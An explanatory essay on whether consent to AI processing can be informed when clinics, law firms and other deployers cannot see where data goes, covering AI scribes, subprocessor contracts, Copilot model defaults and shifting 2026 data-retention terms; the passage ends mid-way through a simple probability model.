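# Can consent to AI processing be informed when the deployer cannot see the data flows?

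## Who asks for consent, who holds the data, and what "informed" means

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives freely after understanding what matters to the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts how it became dominant in medicine during the twentieth century, replacing an older ethos in which patients trusted doctors to decide. It now also comes up whenever a clinic, law firm, school or employer puts other people's information through an AI service. The organisation that uses the service (the deployer) asks the patient, client, pupil or employee (the affected person) to agree. But the deployer did not build the service, usually does not run it, and may not know where the information goes after entering it.

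An AI note-taking tool, or "AI scribe", records a patient's visit, transcribes it and drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and files. KFF Health News' *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?* reports that nearly a third of American physician practices use one. The request for permission tends to be short. The doctor asks whether the patient minds "an AI scribe to help me take notes", and the patient says yes or no. CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), written for clinics in California, treats spoken consent as sufficient and suggests recording it with a one-line chart entry. In England, the health service does not require staff to obtain opt-in consent, though its guidance tells them to mention the tool at the start of the session. But in a poll of 4,039 adults for Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026),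 81% wanted health professionals to tell them about the tool and ask before using it.

Several companies supply the note-taking tool that the doctor asks about. The vendor sells it to the clinic, a model provider runs the underlying AI model, and a cloud host supplies the computers and storage. Tandem Health's *Sub-Processors* lists one such vendor's subprocessors, the further companies it engages to handle a clinic's data. Microsoft Azure supplies both cloud infrastructure and AI models, ElevenLabs turns speech into text, Snowflake stores and analyses platform data, and Intercom handles customer support.

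For the patient's consent to be informed, facts about the recording have to pass from these companies to the vendor, then to the clinic, then to the patient, and her permission has to pass back along the same chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) found that knowledge is divided in the same way in AI supply chains generally. Developers know the limits of their models but not how customers will use them, customers know the use but may not know the limits, and nobody has complete information. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reviewed vendors' materials and found that vendors largely left the consent process to the hospital. The hospital therefore has to explain facts that it knows only second-hand, if at all.

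Many of the 18 clinicians whom Lawrence and colleagues observed and interviewed at a New York academic health centre were unsure how the tool's data was stored or secured. Huang, Jelich and colleagues studied 17 family doctors around Toronto for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026). One doctor recalled not feeling confident of fully answering questions about data storage and access from patients with mental or sexual health concerns. Some of the doctors had training materials from their clinics, but most had tried products on their own, and their knowledge of how the products worked varied. Both samples are small, and both date from 2024, so clinics may be a little better informed now.

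### Which parts of consent fail

Beauchamp and Faden (1995) warn in *Informed Consent* that informed consent is impossible if it requires full disclosure and complete understanding, and that the term loses its moral significance if a signature on a form is enough. Their account requires material information. A material risk is one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know about before deciding, though courts and regulators apply this standard differently.

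Five of the elements they list matter for the clinic: competence, voluntariness, disclosure, understanding and authorisation. Suppose the doctor cannot describe what happens to the recording. The patient's competence is unaffected. Her choice is about as voluntary as it was before, which may not be very: "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one internist in the New York study asked. Disclosure fails outright, because the doctor cannot pass on what she does not have. Understanding goes with it, except for the rare patient who knows the product from somewhere else. (Philosophers disagree about whether valid consent needs understanding at all.)

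Authorisation is harder to judge. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a person consents to another's act under a certain description, and in the consulting room that description is help with taking notes. Such consent arguably covers whatever the tool needs in order to work, including transcription, much as agreeing to a blood test covers the courier and the laboratory. The argument is much less convincing for uses that the note does not need. *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of AI scribes, points out that people who describe their symptoms to get treatment may not expect the recording to be used for algorithm training or commercial development. The patient has authorised something, but how much depends on what she could have expected, and the clinic cannot tell her where her expectations are wrong.

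None of this need appear in the paperwork. Beauchamp and Faden distinguish autonomous authorisation, which a person gives with substantial understanding and without control by others, from approval that merely satisfies an institution's rules. A chart entry recording a spoken yes can establish the institutional kind without establishing the autonomous kind, and it may not establish either if the entry is false. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) describes a proposed class action in San Diego in which the plaintiff alleges that the scribe software inserted statements of consent into charts when nobody had asked the patient. Patients filed a similar suit against two other Californian health systems in April 2026, according to TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*.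 These allegations are unproven, and they concern missing consent, which is a cruder fault than uninformed consent.

The clinic's problem is different from the difficulty of explaining how an AI model reaches its output, though people often confuse the two. A clinic could run an inscrutable model on its own computer and know exactly where every recording is. It could also buy a tool that links every sentence it writes to the words that prompted it, and have no idea which companies keep the audio. *Decision Provenance* (2018), a paper on accountability in automated systems, treats the flow of data between organisations as a concern in its own right, alongside algorithms, and notes that such flows tend to be invisible. Khan, drawing on his experience as a healthcare privacy director, goes further in *Privacy before procurement*. He argues that the hardest questions about these products are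 rarely about the algorithm, and that nearly every healthcare AI project is really a data-sharing project. Whether consent can be informed when the deployer cannot see the data flows is a question about recipients, purposes and storage. Much of the answer already exists in contracts and system settings, unlike a full explanation of a large model's behaviour.

### Six questions a patient might ask

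The best evidence that such facts matter is Lawrence and colleagues' survey of 103 patients. With a brief description of the tool, 84 of them (81.6%) consented, but only 57 (55.3%) did with a longer one that covered the AI features, data storage and the involvement of companies. Because the longer description added several facts at once, we can't tell which of them put people off. The respondents were also young and highly educated, and were recruited through a commercial research app. Refusals in practice can be far rarer. Lawrence and colleagues cite a Kaiser Permanente programme in California in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused after standard notices such as signs or a spoken explanation. That could mean either that patients at large do not mind or that they learn very little from a sign on the wall.

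In Healthwatch's poll, 63% of respondents said that information on how their data is used would make them more comfortable. This need not contradict the reaction of the New York patients, who had an actual explanation in front of them, because people can welcome the prospect of an explanation and still dislike what it contains.

A patient at the clinic might reasonably ask six things before she answers.

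1. Who receives the recording? In the New York survey 77 patients were comfortable with their doctor using the tool, and 61 did not want their data shared with the vendor. At least 35 of the 103 must have held both views. For a tool that runs on the vendor's systems, nobody can honour both, and a patient who learned this would have to give one of them up.

2. For what use? Drafting the note is the use she has in mind. The vendor's staff might also listen to recordings to check quality, or the company might improve its product with them. KFF Health News reports that companies may use data from appointments to improve their software without informing the patient, with fewer restrictions once they have stripped out identifying details.

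3. For how long? According to the Sharp complaint, the clinic told the plaintiff that his file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. A doctor in the New York study recalled hearing "up to a year" from the product team. The difference matters most to someone with something to hide or to fear. Of the New York patients, 80 wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks, and a recording that no longer exists cannot turn up in court.

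4. Does it train models? Deleting a stored file ends the storage. Training is much harder to undo, because, as Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, explain, the influence of personal data stays in the model's parameters after the person withdraws. A patient who would happily try the tool for one visit may refuse a use that she cannot take back.

5. What happens when the terms change? Khan's warning is that the product a clinic approves today may not be the product it uses six months later. Someone content with the present arrangement might agree only if the clinic promises to ask again.

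6. Who answers for harm? Asked who should be responsible for a security breach, 79 of the New York patients named the vendor, 17 the hospital and 6 the physician. For medical errors linked to the tool, 66 named the physician. Those are expectations, not law. A patient who assumes that the vendor would compensate her for a leak may decide differently if she learns that the contract points elsewhere, or that the clinic has never checked.

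Between 96% and 98% of the patients surveyed rated how the audio was used, where it went and who had access to it as important or very important to their decision. People tend to tick "important" when a survey offers it, so the fall in acceptances from 84 to 57 is stronger evidence that these facts are material.

### Why the clinic cannot answer

"We don't know" can describe quite different situations, and they do not excuse the clinic equally.

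Sometimes the clinic could find out by asking or reading. A clinic that uses Tandem Health's tool and cannot say which company transcribes the speech has not looked at the vendor's list of subprocessors. Asking can also help. In July 2025 the American Psychiatric Association sent questions to 31 developers of AI scribes and published the replies. Heidi Health's *American Psychiatric Association (APA) Question Responses* (2025) states that the company stores no audio by default, that transcripts last only as long as the clinician needs them to finish the record, and that its system does not learn from patient data. That gives a clinic something to tell patients about retention and training. However, Heidi mentioned agreements with "all subprocessors" without naming them, some developers did not reply, and the association did not verify the answers. Asking therefore tells a clinic what its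 vendor claims to do, which is useful but does not establish what the vendor actually does.

At other times, someone further up the supply chain has the information but will not share it. For example, the clinic might ask whether staff at the model provider can read transcripts that an automatic filter has flagged. The vendor has the answer in its contract with the provider, but replies that the contract is confidential. Reed and colleagues find that knowledge of risks stays with individual members of the supply chain, most likely for commercial reasons, and never reaches the organisation that uses the system. The clinic cannot get the answer by reading more closely, but it can tell the patient that it asked and the vendor declined to answer, which some patients would find informative. If the clinic never asked, it cannot blame the vendor's secrecy.

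Some facts are not yet known to anyone. The clinic's vendor may keep old transcripts with the names removed, and no one can say whether anyone will be able to match them to patients in ten years. Reed and colleagues add that a supplier may be unaware of a risk it has created, and that some risks arise only when components from different suppliers interact in use. Better testing would reveal some of these facts, but the rest is irreducible uncertainty. Pistilli and Trevelin think AI involves deep uncertainty of this kind, because people who agree to the first use of their data cannot foresee what later systems will produce from it.

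Volunteers in early drug trials have long faced similar uncertainty, because nobody knows all the side effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ignorance is taken to permit informed consent when it results purely from the early stage of the science. The word "purely" limits how far the clinic can rely on this comparison. A trial doctor cannot tell a volunteer about long-term effects that science has not yet established, but a doctor who tells a patient that nobody knows which companies receive the recording, when the vendor's website names them, could have looked them up.

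## Where the data goes after the deployer sends it

The vendor's list of subprocessors gives a doctor the names of some companies and, usually, a few words on what each one does. What those companies may do with the recording depends on their contracts, and the clinic has signed very few of these. The main one it has signed is the data processing agreement, in which the vendor agrees to terms for handling personal data on the clinic's behalf.

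The table shows a plausible route for the data from one recorded visit. The route varies by product, and one company often fills the roles in several rows, as Microsoft Azure does for Tandem Health.

| Step | What happens there | Which document governs it | Is the clinic a party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | Records the visit and sends the audio to the vendor | The vendor's terms of service and data processing agreement | Yes |
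| Transcription service | Turns speech into text | The vendor's contract with the service; the clinic sees an entry in the subprocessor list | No |
| Cloud host | Stores audio, transcript and draft note | The vendor's contract with the host | No |
| Model provider | Drafts the note from the transcript | The provider's own terms, or the cloud host's if the host runs the model | No |
| Safety logs | Automatic filters check for misuse and may keep a copy | The model provider's terms | No |
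| Support staff | Someone opens a file to fix a fault | The clinic's agreement for the vendor's own staff; the vendor's contract for an outside support company | In part |
| Medical record | The doctor corrects the note and files it | The clinic's contract with its records supplier | Yes |

For the steps in the middle, the clinic relies on the vendor's word that similar terms bind everyone else. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* is a public example of a contract between a vendor and a model provider. A vendor that builds a scribe on Anthropic's Claude models is the "Customer" in this contract, and the clinic is not a party. Anthropic agrees to process the data only to provide or maintain its services, unless the law requires otherwise. It also agrees to impose duties "substantially as protective" as its own on each subprocessor, and to be liable to the vendor for their failings, within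 the agreement's limits on liability. Anthropic must tell the vendor about a security breach within 48 hours of discovering it, and it is then up to the vendor to tell the clinic.

If every company in the chain has roughly the same duties, the clinic can arguably rely on those duties without knowing every company's name, provided the contract covers the kind of data being sent. The addendum lists "None" under special categories of personal data, the European term for sensitive data such as health information. A scribe vendor would need to have agreed to different terms, and the clinic can't tell from the public text whether it did.

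Safety logs are probably the destination patients are least likely to guess. Anthropic's addendum allows it to keep customer data after a contract ends where necessary to combat harmful use. *Copilot*, an article by the Swiss IT firm Cyberdine Systems, gives retention periods from Microsoft's documentation for certain advanced Claude models: up to 30 days for inputs and outputs, up to two years for content flagged by misuse checks, and up to seven years for the associated scores. Data from a visit about an overdose or a violent partner could plausibly trigger such a check.

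The model provider has its own suppliers. StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors*, a third-party copy of Anthropic's list from June 2026, includes Sift and Arkose Labs for fraud and abuse detection, and Brave Search for web search. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Sub-Processors* points out that Anthropic names three cloud providers but does not specify which data goes to each.

A clinic learns little by counting the companies on a subprocessor list, because some may never handle the recording. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) puts the number of vendors behind Microsoft's business products at "dozens". A list of sixty companies, two of which handle the recording, would be less worrying than a list of five that all do.

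### What it means to approve a subprocessor

Under European data protection law, a processor (here, the vendor) needs authorisation from the controller (the clinic) before it brings in another company. With specific authorisation, the clinic approves each company by name, and the vendor cannot send data to a company until the clinic has approved it. With general authorisation, the clinic agrees at the outset that the vendor may add companies, and the vendor announces each addition so that the clinic can object. If the clinic doesn't reply, the addition goes ahead. Vendors with thousands of customers have a reason to prefer general authorisation, since under specific authorisation one customer who never replied could hold up a change for all the rest.

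Anthropic's addendum uses general authorisation. The customer has 15 days to object in writing, on reasonable grounds of privacy or security, and otherwise "is deemed to consent to the new Subprocessor". If the customer objects, the two companies try in good faith to find a solution. The clause provides nothing further if they fail.

The vendor has those 15 days to respond. The clinic hears of the new company only when the vendor passes the news on, by which time most of the 15 days may have gone, and the patient may never hear of it. Under this clause, the vendor gives its "consent" to the other software company by not answering the notice.

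Microsoft used to give its customers at least six months' notice of most new subprocessors. According to PPC Land, too little notice was one of seven deficiencies in Microsoft's earlier agreements raised during three years of negotiations with German authorities. The six-month promise was part of Microsoft's remedy, and in November 2025 the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse concluded that customers could use Microsoft 365 lawfully. In May 2026 Microsoft cut the notice period to 30 days for subprocessors that support AI functions. Customers can disable these subprocessors "until at least 6 months after notice". This wording guarantees only a minimum, so Microsoft could keep the option available for longer, but it has not promised to. PPC Land takes the wording to mean that the option expires after six months.

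A customer that disapproves of the new subprocessor may end its subscription without penalty, a right that is more useful the more easily the customer can leave. A two-doctor practice that rents an AI scribe by the month can credibly threaten to leave, but a hospital that keeps its email, files and calendars with Microsoft can't move them in 30 days over one subprocessor. If the product is part of a suite, the customer may have to cancel the whole suite.

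BRYTER's *Addendum Claude*, which concerns the company's AI product BEAMON AI, handles objections differently. If a customer objects to Anthropic, the Claude models are deactivated and the customer can keep using the product's other models, but the objection doesn't entitle it to end the main contract. This right is formally weaker but probably more useful, as long as the other models can do the job, because the customer can refuse one recipient without giving up the product.

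### Microsoft and Anthropic, September 2025 to December 2026

The effect of these terms is clearest in Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Clinics, law firms and schools use that software to write letters, contracts and reports about people who may not know which companies are behind it.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025) reports that on 24 September 2025 Microsoft announced that customers could use Anthropic's models in Researcher, an agent within Copilot, and Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, if an administrator opted in. Microsoft warned in its documentation that the data would be "processed outside all Microsoft‑managed environments and audit controls". Anthropic's terms would apply instead of Microsoft's data protection addendum.

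Microsoft then made Anthropic a subprocessor, which brought the models under Microsoft's addendum. On 8 December 2025 it added a switch for the models to administrators' settings, and from 7 January 2026 the switch was on by default for most commercial customers. It was off by default in the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). The models were not covered by the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process European customers' data within the EU and EFTA. Berry (2026) noted in *Data Risks* that data went to Anthropic's data centres, mostly in Amazon and Google facilities and mainly in the United States. European customers who had opted in under the old terms had to opt in again.

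In September, a customer got weaker protection only if one of its administrators had asked for the models. From January, most customers got better contractual protection but also a new recipient for their data, without anyone on their staff having to decide anything.

Europe was only partly exempt. In spring 2026 Microsoft added a separate setting for Anthropic's models in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, again with processing outside the boundary. It turned the setting on by default for customers in the EU, EFTA and UK who had opened their accounts after 25 March 2026, and told older customers to check their default in the Message Center, its noticeboard for administrators. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces a notice that the setting would be on from 4 May. But in a notice about a rollout later that month, for editing Word documents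 with Claude, Microsoft kept the models off by default in the same countries. A European law firm therefore could not safely assume that its default matched another firm's, or that the same default applied in every Office app.

Lamanna's *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) announced on 5 November 2026 that Microsoft would move processing for EU and EFTA customers inside the boundary by the end of the year. It said the models were off by default for those customers. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft was due to turn the models on for EU and EFTA customers who had made no choice on 9 December, and to retire the option of allowing them only in the Office apps. UK customers are due to get the same change that day, but without the European processing. Anthropic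 handles their data in the United States, according to Constantin's *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (2026).

As of early December 2026, a clinic in France or the UK that has never changed the setting has a few days before another company can start receiving what its staff enter into Copilot.

Knowing which model a product uses is not enough to know who receives the data. Microsoft hosts some OpenAI models on its Azure servers and promises that, for models hosted this way, "Data does not leave Microsoft". But in July 2026 it also made OpenAI a subprocessor. According to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), the setting for this was off on 9 July and would switch on automatically on 24 July unless an administrator refused. GPT-5.6 is available both on Azure servers and through OpenAI as a subprocessor.

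Claude is also covered by different contracts depending on the model and the product. In Copilot, Microsoft's addendum covers the ordinary Claude models. It does not cover Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic stores the data itself. Those two models are off unless an administrator opts in. When developers use Claude through Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, Anthropic is the processor. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, the documentation does not clearly state how long Anthropic keeps that data.

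A careful administrator could have followed nearly all of this by reading the notices, subscribing to changes in the subprocessor list and opening the settings page. It was harder for her to see which model was actually used. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthrophic Models by Default* found that working out from the audit records whether Researcher had used Claude or a GPT model was a matter of "intuition (or guesswork)". Microsoft adds that Researcher may write a report with one model and then refine it with another. Copilot does show an on-screen indicator when Claude is in use, so the lawyer using it might know this even if the administrator's logs did not record it clearly.

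The lawyer's client could see much less. Jersey Finance's *Anthropic Comes to Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the example of a UK legal team that has Researcher analyse contract drafts with Claude enabled, which may send the drafts outside the EU Data Boundary. The client can learn the default for each region from Microsoft's public pages, but she would have to ask when the firm opened its account, whether anyone changed the setting, and which model the lawyer picked. The lawyer might not be able to check either, because only AI administrators and global administrators can see the settings page, according to Cyberdine Systems.

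### Why facts get lost on the way down

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) models AI supply chains as a directed graph. Each model or dataset is a point, and an arrow runs from it to whatever someone builds with it. In one example, a developer adapts another company's language model with data from two hospitals to make an app that transcribes doctors' visits. The owner of a component typically knows what feeds directly into it, and sometimes what lies one step further back, but rarely the whole graph. Owners can't see interactions between components beyond the steps they can see, and longer chains make such hidden interactions more likely.

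If we count companies instead of components, *m* is 1 for a clinic that has read only its own contract. Reading the vendor's subprocessor list raises it to 2. If the vendor buys directly from Anthropic, Sift and Arkose Labs are at 3, and to find them the clinic would have to look up the suppliers of a company it has no dealings with. The fit is not exact, because the graph tracks models and datasets moving toward the user, while a patient's recording moves in the other direction. But information about the recording still has to come back through the same companies.

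The same paper shows, mathematically and in experiments, that explanations of an AI system's decisions become less faithful as the chain grows longer and wider. This finding doesn't fully apply to data handling, because a vendor that has a retention period to copy can repeat it word for word.

The vendor that supplies a clinic's AI tool often doesn't have information about where the data goes, or may not share what it has. Under Anthropic's addendum, a customer such as the vendor can obtain audit reports, subject to confidentiality, and can carry out its own audit at its own expense. It may use the results only to meet regulatory audit requirements or to confirm compliance with the addendum, which leaves little room for showing them to a clinic, let alone a patient. A vendor that never asked for an audit has no results to pass on.

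Vendors may themselves be taking much on trust. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among ten software security practitioners from eight organisations. To address concerns about what model providers keep, the organisations relied mostly on zero data retention (an undertaking not to store prompts and answers after processing), isolated environments and legal review. They often chose providers based on company agreements and internal checks. The group was small, but security specialists are presumably more careful about this than the average scribe start-up. A vendor that tells a clinic the model provider stores nothing is mostly repeating a term of its contract.

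A deployer's size can affect whether it finds out where its data goes. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, find that users often have limited visibility into what happens upstream, but that large enterprise customers can have notable influence over model and infrastructure providers. A national hospital group might obtain a list of recipients that a family doctor could not. The paper also argues that companies deliberately build these supply chains and could build them differently, so their opacity is not inevitable.

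### Tools that an agent picks while it runs

The route a scribe's data takes exists before the patient walks in, even if nobody at the clinic knows it, but part of an agent's route may not exist until the agent is running. An agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web search, an email account or a connector to another company's service. At each step, the model produces a request that names a tool and contains the text to send to it. The software sends the request and returns the answer to the model, which then produces the next request. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork works this way across Outlook, Teams, Word, Excel and file storage, using Anthropic's models.

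Suppose a receptionist asks an agent to arrange a patient's follow-up appointment. The agent reads the note, checks the calendar and drafts a letter. The next patient takes an unusual combination of drugs, so the agent also runs a web search that includes her drugs, age and diagnosis. A search company now has those details, though nobody at the clinic chose to send them. The model created this data flow when it wrote the query.

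A step like this can also take data outside the contract that covers the rest of the task. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, reports that Microsoft's data protection addendum does not cover Web IQ, a set of tools that let AI applications draw on the web. It also reports that customer data used with Web IQ leaves the customer's geographic boundary. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* likewise excluded Bing Search Services from the addendum. A clinic could therefore negotiate good terms for the model and lose them whenever the agent looks something up on the web.

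If the clinic fixes the set of tools, it can still usefully list in advance every company that a request might go to directly, although it can't say which of them will receive anything about a particular patient. Each added connector makes the list longer and less informative. If the agent may open any web page or fetch new tools, nobody can write such a list in advance.

The practitioners Rahman and colleagues brought together proposed treating an agent's actions as part of the supply chain and tracking them like software components. A clinic could use such a record to tell a patient later where her details went, but it would not help the doctor who has to ask for her permission beforehand.

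## How vendor terms change after consent is given

A doctor who had read every contract in the chain could tell a patient accurately where the recording goes, but that account would stay accurate only until one of the companies changed its terms. In 2026, one model provider, Anthropic, changed its data retention terms several times in six months. Changes like these can make a clinic's true statement to a patient false even though the clinic has changed nothing.

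### Anthropic's retention rule, June to December 2026

Before June, some of Anthropic's business customers had zero data retention agreements. These let Anthropic store data only where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse, though it kept the results of its automatic safety checks. Other customers reached Claude through Amazon Bedrock, which runs several companies' models on Amazon's cloud. Their data stayed inside Amazon's systems and Anthropic never saw it, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

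On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and required all inputs and outputs to be retained for 30 days on every platform. Customers with zero-retention terms had to accept this to use the new models, though their terms for older models did not change. On Bedrock the new rule also added a recipient. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told customers who opted in that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary", and that Anthropic required human review. InfoQ reports that security teams had no advance notice, because the setting went live in the same minute as the models.

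Anthropic's reason was that some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and a filter that checks each request and then discards it can miss the pattern. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, the company predicted that the decision would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

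The models were available for only three days before Anthropic withdrew them on 12 June, citing a US government export control directive. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with the 30-day rule still in force (Lutkus, 2026, *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*).

The arrangement on Bedrock then changed again. A July version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that data retained through Bedrock stays with AWS. AWS's *Data retention* now labels the June data-sharing setting "legacy" and states that Amazon does not pass content to model providers. If a model's maker requires human review, Amazon does it. A clinic that told patients in June that Anthropic would receive their words, and never updated its leaflet, would have ended up overstating how widely those words were shared.

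On 19 August, by contrast, OpenAI said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would keep offering zero retention to eligible customers. It agreed that serious misuse may appear only across several interactions, but said it would run automated checks on content that its own staff could not read. It argued that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and with their commitments to the people they serve. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them.

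On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud storage. Until it was ready, eligible customers would get zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes this as a retreat after pushback from businesses. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, one of their complaints was that if another company stores the data, they have to notify all their own customers and update contracts. The work of notifying those customers was therefore part of the reason Anthropic changed the rule.

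Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, reports that the replacement opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data is in the customer's storage. The replacement was not yet available to customers who use Claude through Microsoft Foundry.

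Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets out the present rule. Anthropic's newest and most capable models, including Fable 5.2, come with at least 30 days' data retention by default. Eligible customers can have zero retention for their own internal applications for a limited time. A company that sells a product built on Claude, such as a scribe vendor, may be able to extend zero retention to its own eligible business customers, but only on terms agreed with Anthropic, which can modify or withdraw the arrangement. On Bedrock, the interim arrangement ends on 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which covers Fable 5 and 5.1. Amazon will then again keep all traffic for up to 30 days, though presumably not for customers who have moved to the new system by then.

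### What a clinic could have told its patients

Suppose a clinic's vendor buys Claude directly from Anthropic under a zero retention agreement and moves its scribe to the most capable model available as soon as it comes out. The statements below cover only what Anthropic keeps, not the vendor's own copies.

| When | What the clinic could truthfully have said |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | "The company that runs the AI model does not store the transcript or the draft note, unless it needs to for legal reasons or to deal with misuse. It does keep the results of its safety checks." |
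| 9 to 12 June | "The company that runs the AI model keeps the transcript and the draft note for 30 days, or longer if its safety system flags them or the law requires it. A few of its staff may read them if they are flagged." |
| September | "The company that runs the AI model keeps the transcript and the draft note for 30 days, unless our vendor has a temporary exemption that covers clinics like ours. We have asked, and are waiting to hear." |

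The September statement is awkward because the answer depended on a private arrangement between two other companies. If the vendor had replied, the clinic could have given a definite answer, but it would still have had to say that the answer might change.

A single statement would not have been accurate for all of June either. When Anthropic withdrew the models on 12 June, the vendor would have had to return to an older model, so the May statement became true again for new visits. Transcripts from the previous three days would have stayed in storage until between 9 and 12 July. Two patients who saw the same doctor a week apart and heard the same explanation could have had their words handled differently.

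The May statement would have been true all year if the vendor had stayed with an older Claude model, because Anthropic's rule could make an existing statement false only when somebody switched to a new model. But the clinic doesn't pick the model, and a vendor may announce the switch as an improvement to the notes or not announce it at all.

A more general assurance, such as "Our AI vendor is covered by a HIPAA agreement," would have stayed true after the change but told the patient little. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a clinic needs a business associate agreement with a company that handles patient data on its behalf. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* describes two ways for a software company to connect to Claude under such an agreement, and the assurance could be true of either. One uses zero retention and cannot reach the newest models.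 The other can reach them but retains data for 30 days.

A clinic would also find it hard to reconstruct later what the rule had been. Anthropic's policy took effect on 9 June under the title *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Anthropic later changed the title, and the October version mentions that some organisations can use Fable with zero retention, an option announced in September. All three versions give 9 June as the effective date, so a clinic that had saved the link but not the text could easily conclude that the exception had been there from the start.

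### Who had to switch retention on

Anthropic required zero-retention customers to turn retention on before they could use the new models, and a request to one of those models from a workspace with zero retention returned an error. AWS also blocks such requests on Bedrock. The opt-in requirement gave customers more control than the subprocessor clause in Anthropic's data processing addendum, which treats silence as consent.

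A developer probably turned the setting on, because Bedrock had no button for it at launch and someone had to send a short command. InfoQ adds that some of these commands appeared in a different log source from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a security team that watched only the usual source would have missed the change.

A later switch of model could be even harder to notice. On Bedrock, a project without its own retention setting inherits the account's. Suppose the vendor's engineers allowed retention across the account so they could write code with Fable 5. Months later, a colleague moves the scribe from an older model to Fable 5. She gets no error because the account already permits retention, and Amazon keeps the transcripts from then on. AWS has recommended separate projects for Fable 5, which would prevent this if the vendor followed the advice.

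The clinic learns nothing from any of these steps. Its contract might require the vendor to give notice of new subprocessors, and Anthropic was a new subprocessor for a vendor using Bedrock in June. But if Anthropic was already on the vendor's list, a clause that covers only new companies would not have applied when retention went from zero to 30 days, even though the answer to the patient's question "for how long?" had changed.

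### A switched default and a court order

Under Anthropic's rule, the less private terms applied only if the customer acted, but a vendor can also change a default so that they apply unless the customer acts. *Khan v. Figma*, a proposed class action against a design software company, alleges that Figma changed its terms of service, opted its customers into a "Content Training" setting and trained AI on their content, according to Farley and Saladrigas (2026) in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*.

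Other people's data can end up in Figma, even though it is not a medical product. A hospital designer might paste screenshots of a booking system, with real names and appointment types, into a file for a new patient app. If Figma turned on training by default and nobody noticed, the patients' details could enter a training set. Turning the setting off a month later would stop only further use.

A court can override a deletion promise even if every company in the chain wants to honor it. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, as part of copyright litigation brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and business customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API), except API customers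 with zero retention, whose content OpenAI had not stored.

A scribe vendor on OpenAI's ordinary API terms might have told clinics that the model provider deleted transcripts after 30 days. From mid-May that was false. The court order was public, but a vendor that wasn't following the case would probably have learned of it about three weeks later, when OpenAI published an explanation. OpenAI's contracts made an exception for legal obligations, so it was not breaking its promise. But a patient leaflet that said only "deleted after 30 days" left out the exception that now applied.

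OpenAI's duty to keep saving new data ended on 26 September 2025, except for accounts the publishers had flagged. It still had to keep what it had already saved under the May order. In November the magistrate judge ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld this in January 2026. The sample dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so it did not come from the data saved under the May order. The November order shows that a vendor can be made to give stored conversations to the other side's lawyers in a dispute that has nothing to do with the people who typed them.

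### How long a description stays true

A simple model shows roughly how quickly such changes add up. Suppose *k* companies handle the recording, and each changes a term that matters to the patient *r* times a year on average, at random and independently of the others. The chance that a given company has changed no such term after *t* years is e^(−rt). The clinic's description remains accurate only if none of the companies has changed one, and the chance of that is the product of the *k* individual chances, e^(−krt).

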